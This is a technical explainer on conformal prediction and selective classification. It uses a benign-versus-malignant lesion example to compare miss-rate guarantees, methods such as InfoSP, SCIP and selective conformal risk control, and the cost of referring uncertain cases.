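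*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) gives the general conversion between prediction sets and a classifier that abstains. The classifier abstains on inputs whose sets contain both "benign" and "malignant", and elsewhere it gives the only label in the set. In the other direction, inputs on which the classifier abstains get both labels, and every other input gets a set containing only the classifier's answer. Neither direction changes which inputs get an answer or what the answer is. The conversion assumes that every set contains at least one label.

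*Set-valued classification* (2021) also allows empty sets. An abstention then corresponds to either an empty set or a set with more than one label, so abstaining classifiers are a special case of classifiers that return sets. With 1,000 labels, a set can be much more informative than an abstention, since a set of five labels excludes the other 995. With two labels, sets add only the distinction between "both" and "neither".

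### Errors among all inputs and errors among answers

The conversion keeps the answers but not the guarantee. Conformal prediction limits misses as a share of all inputs, and a both-label set counts as a success. A cap on the error rate among answers excludes abstentions from the count. The table compares the two guarantees for the 1,000 lesions, assuming that the cut-offs can split a group as before.

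| Target | Both-label sets | Wrong single labels | Error among single labels | Abstentions needed to meet the target among answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 100 | 10.6% | 74 | 92 |
| 5% | 210 | 50 | 6.3% | 280 | 36 |
| 2% | 360 | 20 | 3.1% | 400 | 12 |
| 1% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 0 |

With a 5 percent error target, conformal prediction leaves 210 lesions undecided and gets 50 of the other 790 wrong, which is 6.3 percent of its answers. To bring the error among answers down to 5 percent, a system must abstain on 280 lesions. In the bottom row, where the target is 1 percent, no cut-off can meet the target among answers, because the classifier is wrong on 2 percent of even the easiest lesions, so the system would have to abstain on every lesion. Conformal prediction meets the 1 percent target because its 500 both-label sets count as correct, so its ten errors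 are averaged over all 1,000 lesions.

Each selective rule in the table matches a conformal rule with a different α. The system with 280 abstentions makes 36 errors in 1,000 inputs, so conformal prediction at α = 3.6 percent would leave the same number of lesions undecided. But the developer would need to know the classifier's error rates to work out this α in advance.

Researchers on abstention measure wrong answers either as a share of all inputs or as a share of answers. Gangrade and colleagues cap the first, as conformal prediction does, and note that others use the second. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at x has label 1 with probability x. If wrong answers may make up a share ε of all inputs, the system can answer on a share 2√ε of them. At ε = 4 percent, it can answer on 40 percent of inputs, and 10 percent of those answers are wrong. If instead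 only 4 percent of answers could be wrong, it could answer on only 16 percent of inputs. Sadinle and colleagues draw the same distinction between their sets and those of Christophe Denis and Mohamed Hebiri, who control how often single-label sets contain the true label.

The gap is widest in the coin-flip case, where a conformal method at α = 10 percent may still guess on 20 percent of inputs. With the plain recipe, noisy scores produce these guesses because some lesions score above the threshold by chance. A selective rule with an error target below 50 percent would answer on none of these inputs.

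### The error among single-label sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error among single-label sets from the overall miss rate. There are three cases. An empty set always misses, a both-label set never does, and a single-label set misses at some unknown rate σ. If the overall miss rate is exactly α, then

α = (share of empty sets) × 1 + (share of single-label sets) × σ + (share of both-label sets) × 0,

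and so

σ = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

For the 1,000 lesions at α = 5 percent, the formula gives 0.05/0.79, or 6.3 percent, as in the table. At α = 20 percent, 130 sets are empty and 870 have one label, so the formula gives (0.20 − 0.13)/0.87, or 8.0 percent.

When no set is empty, σ equals α divided by the share of single-label sets, so it is higher than α whenever there are any both-label sets. A clinic that sets α at 5 percent and treats single-label sets as 95 percent reliable is then too optimistic. Empty sets lower σ because they use up part of the allowed misses. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes an extreme case, which it calls unusual, where α is 20 percent and 20 percent of the sets are empty. It says most of the remaining predictions should then be correct, and the formula puts their error at zero.

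#### Estimating the error without labels

The formula is useful because a hospital can count its sets before it knows any diagnoses. If n new inputs produce e₀ empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate of σ is (nα − e₀)/s. Suppose the hospital runs its system at α = 10 percent on 2,000 photographs and gets 1,300 single labels and no empty sets. It should expect about 200 misses, all among the 1,300 single labels, which means about 15 percent of those labels are wrong.

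At α = 10 percent, 6.4 percent of the sets for the passport photographs were empty and 92.6 percent had one label. If the sets missed the true label exactly 10 percent of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 3.9 percent among single-label sets, somewhat below the base error rate.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found the estimate noisy when α is large, probably because many sets are then empty and few have one label. If a hospital calibrates separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as men and women, it can also compute the estimate for each group. It cannot do this for malignant and benign lesions, because it does not know how many of the empty sets belong to malignant lesions until the diagnoses arrive.

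#### A correction for a fixed calibration set

The formula is exact when the method breaks ties at random and learns the true label after every prediction. Most systems instead calibrate once, and their long-run miss rate then varies with the calibration set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers had used the formula without allowing for this. Their remedy is to run the method at a stricter level,

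α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is now the number of calibration examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate is then at most α.

With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 5 percent and δ = 10 percent, the correction requires running the method at α′ = 1.6 percent. With 460 examples or fewer, α′ is negative and the method cannot be used. The square-root term comes from a general bound that does not tighten when α is small. The Beta distribution given earlier for the share of sets that contain the true label yields a much smaller correction, with α′ at about 4.1 percent for 1,000 examples.

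The bound on σ that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print for this case has α′ in the numerator, but their own derivation gives α. Running at α′ guarantees a miss rate of at most α, not α′, so the same three cases yield

σ ≤ (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets),

with the shares counted at α′. The difference matters. If 60 percent of the sets have one label and none are empty, the printed version gives 1.6/60, or 2.7 percent, while the derivation supports only 5/60, or 8.3 percent. A method run at 1.6 percent misses about 1.6 percent of the time on average, so the printed figure is a reasonable estimate of σ. As an upper bound it would fail for about half of all calibration sets.

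### Can conformal prediction control the accuracy of its answers?

The conclusion of *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* seems to contradict this formula. It warns against using conformal prediction to select accurate predictions, because the method does not control accuracy on single-label sets. The paper's two systems described earlier both meet a 90 percent target, but the error rate among single-label sets is 11 percent (10/90) in the one that rarely returns both labels and 100 percent (10/10) in the one that returns both labels for 90 percent of inputs.

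The two papers are compatible. Choosing α fixes the numerator of the formula, but the denominator depends on the classifier and the data. A hospital can therefore estimate the error among its single-label sets after running the system, but it cannot set that error by choosing α. It could run the system at several values of α, estimate σ for each and pick one, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest. The estimate for the chosen value would carry no guarantee, because the hospital would tend to pick a value where the estimate happened to be too low.

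An error of 100 percent among single-label sets can arise when a classifier is confidently wrong about one lesion in ten and unsure about all the rest. An abstaining classifier with the same scores and cut-off would do no better, since it would answer only on the lesions it is confidently wrong about. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* argues that single-label sets are usually more accurate than the rest because the network's own confidence is informative, and that conformal prediction adds nothing to this. Checking the error rate among the system's answers on labelled examples before it goes into use would protect the clinic.

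### Guaranteeing the error among answers

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) and *Learn then Test* (2021) provide such a check, which in its simplest form works as follows.

1. Choose a target for the error among answers, a failure probability δ and a list of m candidate cut-offs, without looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each cut-off, count the calibration examples on which the system would answer, k, and the wrong answers among them, x.
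3. Compute an upper limit for the true error among answers. This is the error rate at which x or fewer mistakes in k answers would have a probability of only δ/m.
4. Among the cut-offs whose upper limit is within the target, use the one that answers most often. If there is none, abstain on everything.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) contains a short proof. At a fixed cut-off, the system either abstains, answers correctly or answers wrongly on each calibration example. Given that it answers on k examples, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true error rate among answers, so the limit in step 3 is an exact binomial limit. Dividing δ by m makes all m limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer may choose a cut-off after seeing them.

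With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, any cut-off the abstention procedure returns keeps the error rate among answered cases within the target. Conformal prediction gives no equivalent guarantee for its single-label sets.

#### When no cut-off passes

The procedure needs more data than conformal prediction. If the system makes no mistakes in k answers, the upper limit on its error rate is 1 − (δ/m)^(1/k). The classifier made no mistakes on the six of the 19 calibration lesions that it rated above 0.90, but with δ = 10 percent and only this cut-off, the upper limit is still 32 percent. Certifying a 10 percent error rate with the same δ and a single cut-off would take 22 answers without a mistake, while conformal prediction needs nine calibration examples at α = 10 percent.

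Trying more cut-offs raises the number of answers needed to certify an error rate. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, consider 200 calibration examples, each supplying a candidate cut-off, with δ = 10 percent. Certifying a 10 percent error rate then takes at least 73 answers without a mistake, and 5 percent takes 149. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser bound, the requirements are 380 and 1,520, so 200 examples could not certify even a perfect classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit this increase by testing only about log₂ n cut-offs in a binary search.

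No amount of calibration data would certify a 1 percent error rate on the 1,000 lesions, or any rate below 50 percent in the coin-flip case. In both cases, the procedure abstains on everything with probability at least 1 − δ, which is as uninformative as returning both labels every time.

With a good classifier and enough data, a system can meet the guarantee and still answer most inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was wrong on 6.5 percent of images when it always answered. They used about 5,000 images to choose cut-offs, with δ = 0.1 percent. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the system answered on 78.6 percent of the test images, and 0.92 percent of those answers were wrong.

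#### Why an uncertified cut-off is not enough

A simpler approach is to pick the most permissive cut-off whose error on the calibration set is within the target. Zhou and Wang simulated this with 200 calibration examples and a target of 5 percent. The true error among answers exceeded the target in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on the base error rate. The calibration error at the chosen cut-off tends to be lower than the true error because the developer picked that cut-off for its low calibration error.

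The exact binomial procedure never exceeded the target error rate in these simulations, but it answered less often. When the base error rate and the target were both 10 percent, it answered 54.5 percent of inputs on average, while a system that knew its true error rate could have answered all of them. With a base error rate of 30 percent, it answered no inputs at a 10 percent target and 48.1 percent at a 20 percent target.

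Like the conformal guarantee, this one depends on the new inputs resembling the calibration examples. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs with different error rates. When calibration and test data contained all six groups, the certified procedures exceeded the target in at most 1 percent of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the procedures exceeded it in 9 to 30 percent of trials, with δ set to 10 percent. Using the strictest cut-off for any calibration group reduced this to at most 7 percent, but for the exact binomial procedure at a 10 percent target, it also lowered the answer rate from 62 to 2 percent.

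#### An average guarantee

A developer who is content with a guarantee on average, as in conformal prediction, might hope to adapt the conformal recipe. The obstacle is that a stricter cut-off can raise the error among answers, as it did for the 19 lesions between the cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.80. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to other kinds of error, assumes that the error moves in only one direction as the cut-off changes. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces this assumption with stability, meaning that the cut-off should move little when one calibration example is removed. The developer uses the most permissive cut-off whose calibration error is within α, and the error among answers is then at most

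α + 2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[K] / (n+1).

K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the cut-off shifts when any one example is left out. If n = 1,000, α = 5 percent and K averages 5, the extra term is about 0.95 percentage points, so a developer who wants an error rate of 5 percent should set α to roughly 4 percent. K tends to be small when the classifier ranks its answers well, and is larger when the running error rate stays just above α over a long stretch of the ranking. Developers can estimate K by resampling their data.

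Some methods combine abstention with prediction sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide whether to accept an input and another to build a set for each accepted input. It aims for the smallest sets that meet a required answer rate and a required error rate. With many labels, an accepted input can get a short list of candidates. With two labels, it gets either a single label or both, and getting both is a second kind of abstention. Because a both-label set always contains the right answer, the error rate among single-label answers is higher than the overall miss rate. If the system accepts 900 inputs with a 5 percent miss rate and 100 of them get both labels, the 45 misses fall on the other 800, so 5.6 percent of the single-label answers are wrong.

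### Are empty sets novel and both-label sets ambiguous?

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat both-label sets as ambiguity rejection and empty sets as novelty rejection. This distinction would be valuable in a clinic, because an ambiguous lesion may need a biopsy, while a novel image may mean that the camera is faulty or that the photograph does not show a lesion.

With the plain score, this reading fails. The lesion rated 0.51 malignant, which got an empty set at α = 20 percent, gets both labels at α = 10 percent, although the photograph is the same. Of the 1,000 lesions, 130 of the hardest get both labels at α = 7 percent and empty sets at α = 20 percent. The other 870 get single labels at either setting, 70 of them wrong. Both settings give the same abstaining classifier, and whether the hard lesions are called "novel" or "ambiguous" depends only on whether α is above or below the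 base error rate.

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) explains that when the plain score uses p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, the inputs most likely to get an empty set are those for which all labels are equally probable. Those inputs should instead get a set containing every label. Unfamiliar inputs, meanwhile, may not get an empty set. The probabilities p(y|x) must add up to 1 across the labels, however unusual the input, so a classifier can be almost certain about an image unlike anything in its training data.

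Their alternative is to score each label by p(x|y), which measures how typical the input is of examples with that label. Each label gets its own cut-off. An input that is typical of neither label gets an empty set, and one that is typical of both gets both labels. The example from Sadinle and colleagues shows this with one measurement, centred on −1 for label 1 and on 1 for label 2. The miss rate is 5 percent for each label in both columns, and the figures are calculated assuming unlimited calibration data.

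| | Score based on p(y\|x) | Score based on p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements that get both labels | −0.645 to 0.645 | −0.96 to 0.96 |
| Share of inputs with both labels | 31% | 46% |
| Measurements that get an empty set | None | Below −2.96 or above 2.96 |
| Share of ordinary inputs with an empty set | 0% | 2.5% |
| Set for a measurement of 10 | {2} | Empty |

A measurement of 10 lies nine standard deviations from the centre of label 2 and even further from that of label 1. The score based on p(y|x) still returns label 2 with near certainty, while the score based on p(x|y) flags the input as unfamiliar. The second score separates novelty from ambiguity, so empty sets and both-label sets can occur at the same α. However, it gives the clinic 50% more both-label sets, because each label's region must now exclude unusual values at both ends and so extend further into the other label's range.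 It also gives an empty set for one ordinary input in 40.

The interpretation by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues does hold in one of their illustrations, where a label's score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example with that label. An input far from all training examples then gets high scores for both labels.

It is hard to estimate how typical a photograph is, because an image has thousands of dimensions. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) avoids estimating this directly. For each label, its method, BCOPS, trains a classifier to tell that label's training examples from the new, unlabelled inputs. An input gets an empty set if inputs like it are much more common among the new inputs than among the examples of any label. The method needs a batch of new inputs before it can flag any of them, so it suits a clinic that processes a day's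 photographs together better than one that must answer while the patient waits.

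## Theory: reporting only the informative sets

### What happens when a clinic drops the both-label sets

A clinic will usually act only on prediction sets that rule out a label, and pass cases whose sets contain both labels to a doctor. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the misses are in the sets the clinic acts on, and the miss rate among those sets is above α.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets*, show how reporting only the informative sets can raise the miss rate. Their example uses 30 photographs from CIFAR-10, each of a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. At α = 10 percent, standard conformal prediction missed the true label on three photographs, matching the target. Nine of the sets contained all three labels. Among the other 21, the three misses give a miss rate of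 14.3 percent. The effect can be larger with two labels, because every set with more than one label is uninformative. By the formula for the error among single-label sets, their miss rate is twice the overall rate when half of all sets contain both labels.

An obvious fix is to recalibrate the sets the clinic keeps, using only calibration examples it would also have kept. Li and colleagues tried one such method, Jin and Ren's JOMI, on the same 30 photographs. The misses fell to two among 21 sets, but the sets grew, and five of them again contained all three labels.

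The quantity that the clinic wants to limit is the false coverage rate, which Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced in 2005 for confidence intervals that researchers select after seeing their data. For a batch of new inputs it is

E[(number of reported sets that miss) / max(1, number of reported sets)].

The expectation is over draws of the calibration set and the batch. If the method reports nothing, the ratio counts as zero. When every reported set has one label, the false coverage rate is the fraction of answers that are wrong, averaged over batches.

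### InfoSP, step by step

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) introduced InfoSP, which reports only informative sets and keeps this rate at or below α. The user decides beforehand which sets count as informative, such as all sets that leave out at least one label, all sets with at most two labels, or all sets that exclude "benign". The main condition is that every subset of an informative set must also count as informative. For a batch of m new inputs, the method works as follows.

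1. For each input, find the lowest miss rate at which its conformal set becomes informative, and call it q. If single-label sets are the informative ones in a two-label problem, q is the smaller of the two labels' p-values.
2. Sort the q values from low to high and find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most αk/m. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once.
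3. Report the k inputs with the lowest q values. If no k qualifies, report nothing.
4. Build the reported sets at the miss rate αk/m instead of α. If a set comes out empty, put the likeliest label into it.

Suppose four new lesions arrive in the example with 19 calibration lesions, and the classifier rates their top labels 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. For the first two, the less likely label has a p-value q of 1/20, or 5 percent, because no calibration score is as high as that label's. For the other two, q is 10 and 15 percent. At α = 10 percent, standard conformal prediction returns a single label for the first three lesions. InfoSP starts at k = 4, which requires all four q values to be at most 10 percent, but the largest is 15. At k = 3 the limit is 7.5 percent, and the third value is 10. At k = 2 the limit is 5 percent, which the first two values meet, so InfoSP reports those two lesions.

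A developer can get the same result by building the sets at α, dropping the uninformative ones, multiplying α by the share that remains, and rebuilding the sets at the new level until the list of informative sets stops shrinking. In this example, the list goes from three lesions to two and stays there.

At a miss rate of αk/m, the expected number of misses among all m inputs is at most αk, so even if every miss falls among the k reported sets, the expected share of those sets that miss is at most α. This argument is only a sketch, because k depends on the data and the p-values of different inputs depend on each other through the shared calibration set. Gazin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds, for any classifier and any sample size, as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. If each label is calibrated separately, the guarantee also holds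 when the labels become more or less common, provided that inputs with a given label have the same distribution as before.

On the 30 photographs, InfoSP reported 12 sets, one of which did not contain the true label. In a larger test with images of birds, cats and dogs, Gazin and colleagues used 5,000 images for calibration and 1,000 as new inputs. Keeping only the informative standard sets gave a false coverage rate about 50 percent above the 10 percent target, while InfoSP's rate was close to the target.

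### InfoSP with two labels is a classifier that abstains

If only single-label sets count as informative, InfoSP with the plain score reports the top label wherever its rating is high enough and reports nothing for the other inputs. Gazin and colleagues show that, with two labels, this is the same as a selective classification procedure that Zhao and Su published in 2023. When the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, that procedure is optimal among those that cap the ratio of expected wrong answers to expected answers.

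On the 1,000 lesions, InfoSP at α = 5 percent starts with 790 single labels. The next rounds leave 738, 724 and 721, and the process settles at 720, of which 36 are wrong, with a working miss rate of 3.6 percent. The earlier calculation from the known error rates of the three groups gave the same 280 abstentions and the same 3.6 percent, but InfoSP needs only calibration data. At α = 1 percent, the number of single labels halves in every round, from 500 to 250 to 125, until none are left, because no cut-off can meet that target.

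The threshold procedure for selective classification limits the error among answers for all but a share δ of calibration sets. InfoSP limits it only on average over calibration sets and batches, so it can work with fewer calibration examples. When few inputs are reportable, though, it still needs enough examples to produce very small p-values. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so at α = 5 percent, reporting one lesion in 100 takes at least 1,999 calibration examples, while reporting 72 in 100 takes at least 27.

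#### The size of the batch matters

The false coverage rate can be a weak guarantee because it counts a batch without reports as a success. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* that, for a fixed reporting rule, the false coverage rate equals the miss rate among reported sets multiplied by the probability that the batch contains at least one report. For a batch of 1,000 lesions, that probability is usually close to one. For a single patient, it is the answer rate, so the false coverage rate is the chance that the patient gets an answer and it is wrong. Conformal prediction already limits that chance.

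InfoSP therefore makes no correction for a batch of one, because with m = 1 and k = 1 the working miss rate is α. A clinic that runs the method separately for each patient at α = 5 percent would give the same answers as one that dropped the both-label sets. To get the correction, the first clinic has to process patients in batches.

The same weakness appears in a large batch when the labels are coin flips. Each reported label is wrong half the time, so a procedure can report labels in one batch out of five and still keep the false coverage rate at 10 percent. InfoSP reaches this limit. It reports nothing in about 80 percent of batches, and in the others it reports labels that are no better than guesses.

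### Why InfoSP can report too little

InfoSP lowers the miss rate so that all m inputs together produce about αk misses. If some of those misses fall on sets it doesn't report, the reported sets contain fewer misses than allowed.

With two labels, if only single-label sets count as informative, every unreported set contains both labels and so always includes the true one. Gazin and colleagues show that the false coverage rate is then α(1 − (1−e)^(n+1)), where e is the base error rate and n is the number of calibration examples. For e = 12 percent and n = 100, (1−e)^(n+1) is negligible, so the rate is effectively α. The result requires e to be above α. With a 1 percent error rate and a 10 percent target, a classifier would report every top label and be wrong on 1 percent of them.

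Some of the allowance does go unused if the clinic reports only the {malignant} sets, as a list of patients to call in. A cancer with the set {benign} is a miss, but it never appears on that list. If 60 of every 100 misses are of this kind, the clinic gets a false coverage rate of about 4 percent, although its target was 10 percent. The problem is worse when the list is short. If only one lesion in 20 qualifies, a target of 10 percent means that every set has to be built with a miss rate of 0.5 percent.

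Gazin and colleagues propose a variant, InfoSCOP, that uses part of the calibration set for a preliminary screening. The screening removes inputs that are unlikely to get an informative set, both from the new batch and from the rest of the calibration set, and InfoSP runs on what remains. The reported share k/m is then closer to one, so the tightening is milder. InfoSCOP does not help when a set only has to leave out some label to count as informative, because InfoSP already uses nearly all of its allowance there and the screening leaves less calibration data.

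#### InfoSP+ and SCIP

Li and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. Their framework, SCIP, first assigns every input one informative set, which with two labels can simply be the top label. It then gives that set a trust score, such as the estimated probability that the set contains the true label. Apart from a random tie-break, the p-value of a new input is

(1 + number of calibration examples whose own set missed and whose trust score is at least as high) / (n+1).

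The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then picks the inputs to report. The count includes only misses of sets that the method might report, so misses that the user would never see don't use up any of the error allowance.

InfoSP+ is the version for general definitions of "informative". InfoSP builds every reported set at the same tightened miss rate and leaves out any input whose set is still uninformative at that rate. InfoSP+ instead raises the miss rate for such an input just enough to make its set informative, then checks whether sets like it are reliable. Li and colleagues prove that false coverage stays within α for any sample size and that, when samples are large, a simplified InfoSP+ reports everything a matching version of InfoSP does. The table shows their results on the vehicle, aircraft and bird photographs at α = 10 percent, with 30 new photographs in each run.

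| Method | Sets reported in the example | Misses in the example | Average sets reported, 100 runs | False coverage rate, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sets, uninformative ones dropped | 21 | 3 | 23.2 | 11.8% |
| InfoSP | 12 | 1 | 16.4 | 9.2% |
| InfoSP+ | 21 | 2 | 22.9 | 9.5% |

The difference was much larger in a drug-discovery task, which involved finding drug-protein pairs that bind strongly. An interval for the binding strength counted as informative only if it lay entirely above the median, which ruled out more than half of the 6,000 test pairs. The target false coverage rate was 20 percent. Dropping the uninformative standard intervals left 352 intervals, with a rate of 35 percent. InfoSCOP reported between 5 and 31 intervals, depending on how strictly it screened, with a rate of at most 5.3 percent. InfoSP+ reported 215 intervals with a rate of 20.6 percent. This is slightly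 above the target, but the guarantee applies to the expected rate, which an average over 100 random splits only estimates.

None of this helps a clinic that reports single labels of either kind in a two-label problem. Li and colleagues show that SCIP then reproduces the procedure of Zhao and Su, as InfoSP already does. SCIP does help the clinic that lists suspected cancers, because it then compares a new lesion only with benign calibration lesions that the classifier rated at least as likely to be malignant as the new one. Cancers that the classifier missed therefore no longer count against the list.

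#### Choosing the set and the report together

The method of Solomon and colleagues, OGInfoSP, decides in one step whether to report an input and which set to give. It values each candidate set at

wP + μ(P − (1 − α)),

where P is the estimated probability that the set contains the true label, w is a weight such as one divided by the number of labels, and μ is a price on unreliable sets. The method takes the set with the highest value and reports it if that value is above zero. It raises μ from zero until the estimated false coverage rate is within α.

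With three labels rated 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α = 10 percent, the most likely label alone has value 0.5 − 0.4μ, and the two most likely together have value 0.4 − 0.1μ. The method reports the single label when μ is below 1/3, the pair when μ is between 1/3 and 4, and no set when μ is above 4. With two labels, a pair would contain every label, so the only set the method can report is the top label alone, which has positive value when its rating is above μ(1−α)/(1+μ). OGInfoSP is therefore also a cut-off on the top rating, and is again the same as Zhao and Su's procedure.

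In simulations and image tests with ten labels, OGInfoSP scored higher than InfoSP and InfoSCOP on the share of inputs with a correct reported set, weighted to favor smaller sets. Its advantage was largest when "informative" meant excluding a particular label. The guarantee for any sample size requires that increasing μ never shrinks an input's set. This condition holds when the user limits the number of labels in a set.

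A second version, OGInfoSP-Cal, fixes μ from the calibration set alone, so patients can arrive one at a time. For any sample size, it is proven to limit only the chance that a patient gets a report and the report misses the true label. The false coverage rate over many patients is guaranteed to be within α only in the limit of large samples, although the two versions behaved almost identically in the experiments.

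Solomon and colleagues also describe what should happen to inputs for which no set is reported. In their example, a patient whose set contains both "healthy" and "sick" goes for further tests, and the guarantee covers only the other patients. None of the methods so far guarantees anything about the referred group, such as how many of its members are ill.

### Accepting inputs first, then building sets

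*Selective Conformal Risk Control* accepts inputs before it builds their sets. It ranks them by the classifier's confidence and picks the cut-off that accepts at least a required share ξ. It then discards the calibration examples below the cut-off and runs the conformal recipe on the rest. The recipe is valid only if the accepted calibration examples and the accepted new input are still exchangeable. The SCRC-T version ensures this by including the new input when it computes the cut-off, so it has to repeat the calculation for every patient.

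The method guarantees that the average miss rate among accepted inputs is at most α. Unlike a bound on the false coverage rate, this guarantee is meaningful for a single patient. But accepted inputs can still get both labels. The table shows the results for the 1,000 lesions at α = 5 percent, again assuming that cut-offs can split a group.

| Acceptance rate | Rejected | Accepted with both labels | Single labels | Error among single labels |
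|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 210 | 790 | 6.3% |
| 85% | 150 | 98 | 752 | 5.6% |
| 72% | 280 | 0 | 720 | 5.0% |

The top row is ordinary conformal prediction and the bottom row is ordinary abstention. In the middle row, 248 lesions have no answer, and whether each is rejected or given both labels depends only on how unsure the classifier was.

SCRC-I calculates both cut-offs once, from the calibration set, and its guarantee holds with probability 1−δ over the draw of that set. It needs safety margins for the acceptance rate and for the misses, which can be large. With 1,000 calibration examples, 100 candidate values for each cut-off, δ = 10 percent, α = 10 percent and an acceptance rate of 70 percent, the margin for misses is 8.0 percent of all inputs. The method allows only 6.6 percent, so no cut-off qualifies, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

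The experiments used CIFAR-10 with all ten labels and retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease. With α = 10 percent and ξ = 70 percent, SCRC-I had error rates of 9.6 and 9.4 percent, and its sets averaged about 2.4 and 2.6 labels. Accepted images had much smaller sets than rejected ones. The error rates are higher than the published rule should permit. With the 10,000 calibration images used for CIFAR-10, the rule would limit the error on accepted calibration images to 7.9 percent, even with only one candidate for each cut-off. The experiments may have applied only the margin for the acceptance rate, in which case the reported sets are smaller than the guarantee requires.

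Four confidence measures gave valid results on CIFAR-10 but sets of different sizes. Three of them (the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy) rank inputs identically when there are only two labels, so the choice among them would make no difference to a benign-or-malignant classifier. The guarantee does not cover an optional search for a cut-off that gives smaller sets, nor does it cover rejected inputs, for which the developer has to arrange a fallback such as human review or a more specialised model.

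### Models trained to return a set or abstain

The model in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* learns to abstain during training. One part predicts the outcome and another decides whether to accept the input. The training loss includes the prediction loss on accepted inputs and a fixed penalty on declined ones. A further penalty on accepting any input means that, where similar training examples are rare, the model accepts only inputs with a lower expected loss. It therefore learns to decline unfamiliar inputs as well as ambiguous ones.

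With unlimited data and perfect training, every accepted input gets a set that contains the true label with at least the chosen probability. Conformal prediction can't give this guarantee for each individual patient, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a model trained on a finite dataset. The procedure therefore measures set coverage among accepted inputs afterwards and reports it with a confidence interval. To avoid setting aside data only for this, it trains several models, each on a different part of the data, checks each on the part it has not seen, and combines them.

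One test predicted deaths in intensive care, a two-label problem, using 90 percent prediction sets and an abstention cost of 0.5. That cost equals the entropy of an outcome with a probability of about 80 percent. Ignoring the penalty for unfamiliar inputs, the model therefore abstains when the likelier outcome has a predicted probability below 80 percent. A 90 percent set contains a single label only if that label's predicted probability is at least 90 percent, so patients between 80 and 90 percent are accepted but still get both labels. The combined model had an estimated set coverage of 93.8 percent among accepted patients (interval 93.4 to 94.2), and 93.9 percent on 6,000 patients held out for checking. These figures include sets with both labels, so they don't measure the error rate among single-label sets.

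Another experiment trained models only on patients over fifty, with age removed from the data, and tested them on younger patients too. Patients the models decline go to a clinician. A model that abstained only when its prediction was uncertain accepted 66 percent of the younger patients, with an average loss of 0.95. The model with the penalty for unfamiliar inputs accepted 42 percent, with a loss of 0.48. On patients over fifty, the two had almost the same loss and acceptance rate.

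## Decision theory: what a both-label set is worth

A doctor who receives {benign, malignant} for a lesion still has to treat it, wait, or refer the patient, and the set doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely. Of the 1,000 lesions, 210 get both labels at α = 5 percent (the 150 hardest and 60 from the middle group). The classifier's top label is right on 138 of these 210, or 66 percent.

If doctors see only the sets and have nowhere to send patients with both-label sets, they may do worse than with no sets. Tossing a coin for these 210 lesions would give about 105 errors, while accepting the top label would give 72. Adding the 50 errors among the single-label sets brings the totals to about 155 and 122. Doctors who can diagnose these lesions better than the classifier gain from the sets. If they are right on 80 percent of the 210, the total falls to 92.

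A both-label set means only that the classifier's score for its top label fell short of a cut-off. This is useful as a signal to look again or refer the patient, so its worth depends on the cost of the second look.

### What a referral costs

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a referral has a loss of c and always settles the diagnosis. The table shows the total loss for the 1,000 lesions if the clinic refers every both-label set. The bottom row is for Chow's rule, which refers a lesion when the chance of misdiagnosing it is above c.

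| Rule | Referrals | Wrong answers | Cost at c = 0.1 | Cost at c = 0.3 | Cost at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Conformal, α = 10% | 55 | 100 | 105.5 | 116.5 | 127.5 |
| Conformal, α = 5% | 210 | 50 | 71 | 113 | 155 |
| Conformal, α = 1% | 500 | 10 | 60 | 160 | 260 |
| Cut-off based on c | 400, 150 or 0 | 12, 62 or 122 | 52 | 107 | 122 |

When a referral counts as 0.3 of an error (c = 0.3), conformal prediction at α = 5 percent beats always answering but refers too many lesions. The 60 referrals from the middle group count as 18 errors and prevent only 12. At α = 10 percent, it refers too few. Referring another 95 of the hardest lesions would count as 28.5 errors and prevent 38. At α = 1 percent, it refers 100 of the easiest lesions, which counts as 30 errors and prevents two.

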